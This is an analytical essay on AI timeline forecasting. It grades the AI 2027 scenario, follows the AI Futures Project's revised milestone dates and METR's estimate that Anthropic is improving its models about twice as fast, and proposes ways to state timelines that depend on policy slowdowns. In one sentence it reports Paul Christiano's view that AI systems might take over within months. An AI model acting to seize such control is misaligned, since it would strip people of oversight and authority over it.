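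In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity in the AI 2027 story. A multiplier of 1 means progress was as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when the team published the story in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion in June. The actual rise took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier was about a third.

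Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. They sorted the predictions into categories and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower overall figure because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies have.

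That choice seems reasonable, but it moves the forecast by almost a year. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 84% of the story's pace, dividing 21 months by 84% puts the start of that period in May 2027. A pace of 58% puts it in April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 65%, which gave late 2027 for the start and mid-2029 for superintelligence. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

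AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.

METR's 80% time horizon was on pace, growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had shared widely. The first comparison uses a corrected curve and is the fairer test of the model, but readers in 2025 had seen the faulty graph, and the team drew the corrected curve after much of the data had come in.

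The weakest result was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to people developing AI software. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level by the team's own estimate, and objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The 17% figure was low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how large uplift was in early 2025. The team now thought that uplift at the end of 2025 was about as large as it had originally believed it to be when the story began.

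By July 2026 newer data had raised the overall figure from 65% to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because the team had stopped counting its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. It had also dropped some predictions about computing power, most of which had been accurate.

The story was less accurate about people's reactions. The largest numerical error in August was about how much the public would care about AI. In the story, the Chinese government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of that.

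### Medians from April 2025 to August 2026

The team changed its milestones. It replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone applies roughly the same test to research, and is reached when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

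| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion; Lifland: superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

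Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the story. The dates moved later again during 2025, Lifland's by about two years even though the new milestone was easier. In that period the team corrected its model, saw slow progress on SWE-bench and lowered its estimate of uplift.

The forecast dates then moved about a year and a half earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that this was because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. METR (2026) had revised its set of test tasks in January, which cut the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. New models also stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated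 Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A steady-doubling calculation shows roughly how much these two changes matter. The record 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) from there takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes about 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. The faster doubling accounts for 18 months of the 24-month difference, and the lower threshold for the other six. METR's data supported the faster doubling, but the lower threshold was based on one person's impression of one model.

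Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and not to AI doing AI research.

In August the team described its timelines as only slightly shorter, though Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months. The team had added two ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumed that u was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubled every 5 months, and that u would be 20 with an Automated Coder. u − 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives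 a date of May 2028. His full model also counts AI's help with research, and it produced an earlier date.

The starting value was hard to estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4. In Kokotajlo's calculation, a starting value of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a value of 4 gives September 2027.

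Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without realising. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave these 80% intervals for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
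|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. After examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

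The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
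| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The benchmarks were running out of problems that the best models could not solve.

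Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. The researchers' access is a good reason to take their judgement seriously, but readers have to trust them on the AI share in particular.

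### Why the estimate surprised the team

The AI Futures Project inferred that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the pace it would otherwise have had. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase in the main estimate of 1.9 gives the same figure, 1.72 before rounding. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. According to Lifland and colleagues, a speed-up of that size put reality five months ahead of the original story. Uplift had been the story's weakest measure in February, but by November a closely related measure was ahead of schedule.

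For AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, it must help individual researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of overall progress would require. If better algorithms and more computing power each used to supply half of progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work done, so tripling the pace of that progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much work, which she raises to perhaps ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

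However, the surprise depends on the figure of 1.9. The same arithmetic with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives an AI speed-up of only 1.32. That is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Greenblatt had also said in advance what would change his mind. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that a fourfold speed-up of researchers' work would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. He thought such a speed-up very unlikely, but said that if he came to believe in it, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. METR's findings came close to meeting that condition, so a large revision in November looks less like panic.

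Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The team's error was therefore partly about the present, because outside forecasters had to guess at a quantity that Anthropic was already estimating.

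Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations was that AI was already close to automating coding. Another clue is research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the model runs that matched METR's findings, AI in September 2026 typically had the research taste of a median human researcher. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also surprised and could not say whether the cause was better coding, better research ability or something else.

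### The November forecast

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given that a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Several methods supported the earlier date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
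| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last method is the least convincing. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4 in 100 runs had a speed-up that large, so the filter relies on the model's most extreme runs even though the model has just failed a test. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but they all draw heavily on data from one company.

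### Responsive or overconfident?

A good forecaster may revise often. If a forecaster's probabilities make good use of the evidence, nobody can predict which way the next change will go. The squared changes should then add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known, where p is the first probability. For a first probability of 55%, that is about 0.25. Correcting the 2025 model cut Lifland's modelled chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%, a squared change of about 0.06. If new evidence then raised it to 70%, that would add 0.16, and the total would be close to 0.25 with a year still to go.

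Swings of that size are therefore compatible with good forecasting, but several more would suggest overreaction. The team moved its dates in both directions and usually said why, which counts in its favour. The first change, however, came from fixing mistakes rather than from news about AI.

The team's date intervals have held up so far. An Automated Coder in the second half of 2027 would fall inside all three of the August intervals, although Lifland's covers 43 years, which makes a miss unlikely. The model's range for the current speed-up was too narrow if METR is right. Among many predictions, an outcome given a 4% chance should occasionally occur, but this one concerned the feedback from AI to AI research, which largely determines how soon the later milestones arrive. So the team was responsive, but probably also overconfident about a quantity it could barely observe.

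### Evidence since the November forecast

Ten days after the forecast, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had noted in January that even its revised test had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

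The scenario's forecasts may be less accurate for work inside AI companies than for benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as the companies' figures. That gap is nearly seven doublings, or about 27 months of growth at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in April. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the scenario's. Both sets of figures could be right, because benchmark tasks and the messy work inside companies measure different things, but the team's milestones depend on the messy work.

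None of the forecast dates for those milestones has arrived. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The end of 2027 will be the first real test of the November forecast, provided companies have not slowed down by then. People may still disagree about the result, because the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by what a company would choose if it had to give up either its people or its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.

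## How to state an AI timeline that policy can change

The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland and colleagues say the date assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and then urge companies and governments to slow down. If companies and governments do so, the date should turn out to be wrong. Forecasters and policy researchers have proposed several ways to publish a timeline so that readers can see how uncertain it is and how much it depends on what they do.

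### Publish the whole curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, argues that no single number can stand in for a forecaster's full set of probabilities. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 for AI that can match top human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The curve peaks in 2028, has a median of 2030 and has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people who hear "four years" will think of three to five, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25 years. Ord also divided the curve by American presidential terms:

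| Presidential term | Chance that the AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later terms | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Naming one year also puts a forecaster's reputation at risk. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had not been their median forecast. Ord expects that if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will dismiss both the forecasters and their wider concerns.

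Ord gives two reasons for a broad curve. The first is that well-informed people disagree about AI timelines, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that equally capable colleagues are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Many of those colleagues come from other fields and have evidence that no one person can fully judge. The second is that the experts' own curves are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their curves overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would give a reasonable forecast. The average is wider than a typical expert's curve because it includes both the earliest and the latest views. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038.

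A broad probability curve does not justify a minister in planning only for the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt. Slow projects can still be worthwhile under a broad curve. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

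One reader of the essay objected online that explaining a probability distribution to most friends would take an hour. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is easy to remember, but it leaves out how late AI might come. Another reader proposed giving three dates, by which AI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have arrived, much as American universities publish the range of their students' test scores. This seems better for officials, provided they know there is only a 50% chance that AI will arrive between the first and last dates.

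A third commenter agreed that the curve should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because few people are working on the problem now, early arrival is more dangerous, and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes late. These reasons concern where to put effort. If a forecaster publishes an earlier date because early arrival matters more, readers can't tell how likely early arrival is.

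The same commenter prefers to state probabilities mostly as they were before considering other experts' opinions. If every expert published an average of everyone's views, a reader who averaged the experts would count the same opinions several times. Ord's argument from disagreement therefore applies best to a government or a reader combining many forecasts. An individual expert can help them more by publishing their own curve and showing any adjustment for other people's views separately.

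### Does the November evidence weaken the case for breadth?

After Ord wrote, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how people changed their forecasts in response. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median forecast for AI that learns on the job as well as a human had been 2032, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. But Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, so the disagreement Ord relies on remains.

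The evidence gives readers a reason to trust some experts more than others. Suppose one group gives the AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 4%. A reader who trusts them equally would average these to 27%. If METR's finding was three times as likely under the first group's view of AI as under the second's, the reader should now give the first group 75% of the weight, which raises the average to about 39%. Todd's review of recent forecasts also supports unequal weights, because it found that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did.

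Ord's curve may now start too late. He gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028, if nobody slows down. A reader who gave their view a one-third weight and assumed that everyone else put the chance at zero would still get 12% to 22%. Ord's milestone is harder to reach, because AI must also be doubling the pace of science and technology, but the gap between the forecasts is large.

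Faster progress at one company makes early arrival more likely, but it affects the late part of the curve less because it doesn't show that the last steps will be easy. METR's finding surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose members are among the closest observers of AI progress. If they can be that surprised about the present, a narrow range for the future is hard to justify.

### One probability or a range of them

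A broad curve can still give precise probabilities. Kokotajlo's gives 28% for the current presidential term, although it would be hard to say why the figure should be 28% rather than 33%. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against always having a precise best guess, raised this objection with the AI 2027 team in June 2025. Ryan Greenblatt defended single probabilities in the discussion that followed.

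Under DiGiovanni's rule, forecasters should not state a probability more precisely than their reasons allow. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether a median should be 40 or 50, and either has no reason to prefer one or has reasons on both sides and cannot tell which are stronger. The forecaster should then keep the whole range from 40 to 50. Forecasters can still reject a number when they have reason to. For example, someone choosing between 2030 and 2060 as a median for AGI can reject 2060 because AI is improving so quickly.

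Imprecise probabilities also change how people compare plans. On DiGiovanni's account, plan A is better than plan B only if its average result is at least as good under every probability in the range and better under at least one. If neither plan is better in this sense, the expected consequences permit either. For example, suppose a government could build an AI testing centre for $200 million, and the centre would prevent $1 billion of damage if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2030 but would otherwise be useless. It pays off on average if the chance of arrival by then is above 20%:

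| Official's probability | Average net benefit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $150 million | Build |
| 25–50% | $50 million to $300 million | Build |
| 10–50% | −$100 million to $300 million | Either choice is permissible |

Greenblatt's best argument, which applies to cases like the last row, is that a range covering every reasonable view of a contested question would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so it would rarely help anyone choose between plans. He would instead include doubt about a model in a single estimate. An official who is 60% confident in a model that gives 50%, and would otherwise say 10%, gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, and builds the centre. Greenblatt thinks people who use ranges will, on average, get worse results than people who act on their best estimates.

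DiGiovanni replied that the 60% would be just as arbitrary as the number it was meant to improve. Greenblatt had also taken the rule to mean doing nothing unless a plan looks good across the whole range, but DiGiovanni gives inaction no special status. In the last row, leaving the centre unbuilt needs as much justification as building it. DiGiovanni also said that ranges don't have to include nearly everything, especially for questions about the near future.

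Both have a point, but the official still has to decide. On DiGiovanni's view, the official in the last row can do so on other grounds, such as a duty to protect the public, while Greenblatt's view requires a number that may look much better founded than it is. One number is still useful in a published forecast because a range can't be given a single Brier score. If the AI arrives by the end of 2030, a forecast of 10–50% scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.81. A forecaster could publish one curve for scoring, along with the range of medians that equally defensible inputs would produce. DiGiovanni worries that a precise curve published for illustration will mislead readers, so the forecaster should say that the choice within that range was arbitrary.

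Neither the curve nor the range will cover something the model leaves out. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead reported that the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A forecaster could reach the same lower figures by assuming a 25% chance that the model is badly wrong and, in that case, a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035. Publishing those assumptions would let readers disagree with one of them without rejecting the whole forecast.

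Unknown factors can also make AI arrive sooner. In August, Halstead and Eli Lifland both moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown factors, and Lifland noted that a similar adjustment to the 2025 model had looked wise so far. The next big surprise, METR's report, pointed toward an earlier arrival.

### Say which human decisions the date assumes

Until August 2026, readers could not tell whether the AI Futures Project's dates allowed for a slowdown. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team admitted that its supporting documents had implied the dates did, but that the forecasters had not thought much about the question and some had assumed the opposite. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 is unclear in the same way. His 28% for the current presidential term may or may not have included some chance that the president would intervene.

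The team then settled on the condition that development goes as fast as technically feasible, because it thought this would be more informative than estimating the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. By November the condition had become "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is not quite the same. If investors lost confidence and stopped paying for data centres, AI would develop more slowly than technically feasible without anyone having slowed it deliberately, and a reader would not know whether the forecast still applied.

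Such conditions matter more now that people inside AI companies want a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he opposed a general pause but proposed letting governments block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues went further, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

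A forecast might say that a milestone will arrive in 2027 unless policy causes a "substantial" delay. A 90-day wait could then move the milestone from November 2027 to February 2028. The forecast has failed if 90 days is too short to count as substantial; otherwise, it has not been tested. Forecasters can avoid this argument by stating in advance how long a delay must be to count.

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a slowdown is. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Oscar calculates that adding the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's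 timelines delays the median by 7 to 9 months.

### Why 60% and 45% can both be right

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the AI is 60% likely to arrive by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

A pension fund that can't influence AI policy should plan around 45%. A legislator deciding whether to support a slowdown needs both the 60% estimate without the law and the 10% estimate with it, because the difference shows how much a slowdown might achieve. The 45% would mislead the legislator, since it already assumes a 30% chance that the law passes. A safety researcher who wants to be ready in case politicians do nothing should use the 60%.

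The calculation is harder if governments are more likely to act when AI is close. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is close, which would make arrival by the end of 2030 90% likely without a slowdown, and an even chance that it is far off, which would make arrival 30% likely. If nobody could slow it down, the chance would still be 60%. But suppose governments have a 50% chance of acting if AI is close and only a 10% chance if it is far off. In 100 such cases, they would act in 30, and the other 70 would break down as follows:

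| Cases without a slowdown | Number | AI arrives by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is close | 25 | 22.5 |
| AI is far off | 45 | 13.5 |
| Total | 70 | 36 |

The AI arrives in 36 of those 70 cases, or 51%. With a 10% chance of arrival in the 30 cases with a slowdown, the overall chance is 39%, not 45%. The chance of arrival "if nobody slows down" is therefore 60% if the forecaster imagines preventing every slowdown, which is the figure a legislator needs, or 51% if the forecaster looks only at cases in which governments chose not to act. Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is near or far, so it could underestimate how much that possibility reduces the chance of early arrival.

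A forecast may itself cause the slowdown. If the 60% forecast alarms governments and raises the chance that they act from 30% to 60%, the overall chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 45% to 30%. To publish a correct overall figure, a forecaster has to allow for this reaction, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument. The separate forecasts of 60% if governments don't act and 10% if they do need not change, because each already assumes a decision.

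If governments do slow AI down and it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the 60% can't be judged right or wrong. This is fair to an honest forecaster, but a bad one might never be scored. Publishing all the parts of the forecast solves much of this problem, because the other parts can still be scored. The forecaster's 10% would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and the 30% chance of a slowdown would get a poor one of 0.49. People could also check the forecaster's view of the technology itself by scoring predictions about AI's abilities that came due before the slowdown began.

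Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, raises a more basic objection in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation about *AI 2027*. She argues that trying to predict AI accurately makes good outcomes less likely because readers come to see the future as something that happens to them. A friend of hers in AI safety found *AI 2027* discouraging. Kokotajlo told Huang that he did not expect to influence events much, and that people would understand policy proposals better once they knew where AI was heading by default. Huang thought he underrated his influence and could have published the forecast and the proposals together.

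Her criticism of the presentation is fair, since a story with a date in its title gives little sense of which decisions could change that date. But accurate forecasts still help people who want to change the future. If a slowdown would only reduce the chance of arrival by 2030 from 60% to 55%, campaigners should probably try something else, and they can learn that only from someone who tries to estimate both probabilities accurately.

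### Use forecasts to build scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think one is unlikely or disagree about the probability, because the damage would be so great. Sarma and colleagues want officials to plan for advanced AI in the same way, including scenarios in which it comes very soon.

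Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may go on disagreeing until it is too late to prepare. They also argue that officials can do little with a bare probability, since they cannot infer from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would make it less likely. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions about different investment or diplomatic decisions. They consider the evidence for specific dates weak, but the general shift towards earlier forecasts a strong signal.

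Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, are useful in nearly every scenario. The value of others depends on when AI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make most sense if it comes soon, whereas waiting to see how jobs change is safer if it comes late. Even then, a government has to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining programmes years before it needs them. Sarma and colleagues also suggest matching each policy to the right kind of evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should not wait for widespread use.

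To keep plans up to date, they propose signs that should lead officials to reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, because governments changed little when AI passed earlier thresholds that had once seemed remarkable. That caution is reasonable, but officials could keep a promise to reconsider without taking any action. They could at least commit in advance to a review date and to publishing the conclusions.

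Scenarios cannot replace probabilities altogether, because choosing "plausible" scenarios requires a judgement about likelihood and no government can prepare fully for all of them. Suppose an agency can afford only one of two equally expensive plans. An emergency plan would save $20 billion if AI arrives by the end of 2030, and a retraining plan would save $5 billion if it arrives after 2035. The emergency plan is better on average unless late arrival is more than four times as likely as early arrival. The agency needs to know whether the chance of early arrival is closer to 5% or 50%, but not whether it is 40% or 45%. If forecasters refuse to give even a rough probability, officials may treat the most vivid scenario as the forecast, as many people did with the high-emission climate scenario RCP8.5.

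### A model statement

A forecaster can combine these proposals in one short statement, provided the milestone is definite enough to check. A reader criticised Ord for choosing milestones such as AI being able to take over the world, because people could argue for years about whether it had happened. Ord replied that the result of a stricter test, such as AI being able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs, depends on the hardest 1%, some of which people may keep for themselves for legal or personal reasons. A workable compromise is for a panel chosen in advance to vote on whether the milestone has been reached, which still relies on judgement but settles the question.

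With invented numbers that match the example above, a forecaster might write:

> There is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2030, at least seven of ten named outside evaluators will agree that an AI system can match top human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. This assumes that no law, agreement or voluntary policy stops or restricts the training of the most advanced models for more than 90 days in total. Under that assumption, the median date is late 2029 and the 80% interval runs from mid-2027 to 2040, though other inputs that seem equally reasonable would put the median anywhere from 2028 to 2033. The 60% combines the forecasting model's estimate of 65% with a 20% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case the probability is about 40%. There is a 30% chance that such restrictions will last more than 90 days, which would reduce the chance of arrival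 by the end of 2030 to 10%, so the overall chance is 45%. This forecast uses evidence available on 5 December 2026. If the longest 80% time horizon that METR has measured does not double in the first half of 2027, the median will move at least a year later. If outside investigators find that a second company has also doubled its pace of progress, the median will move at least six months earlier.
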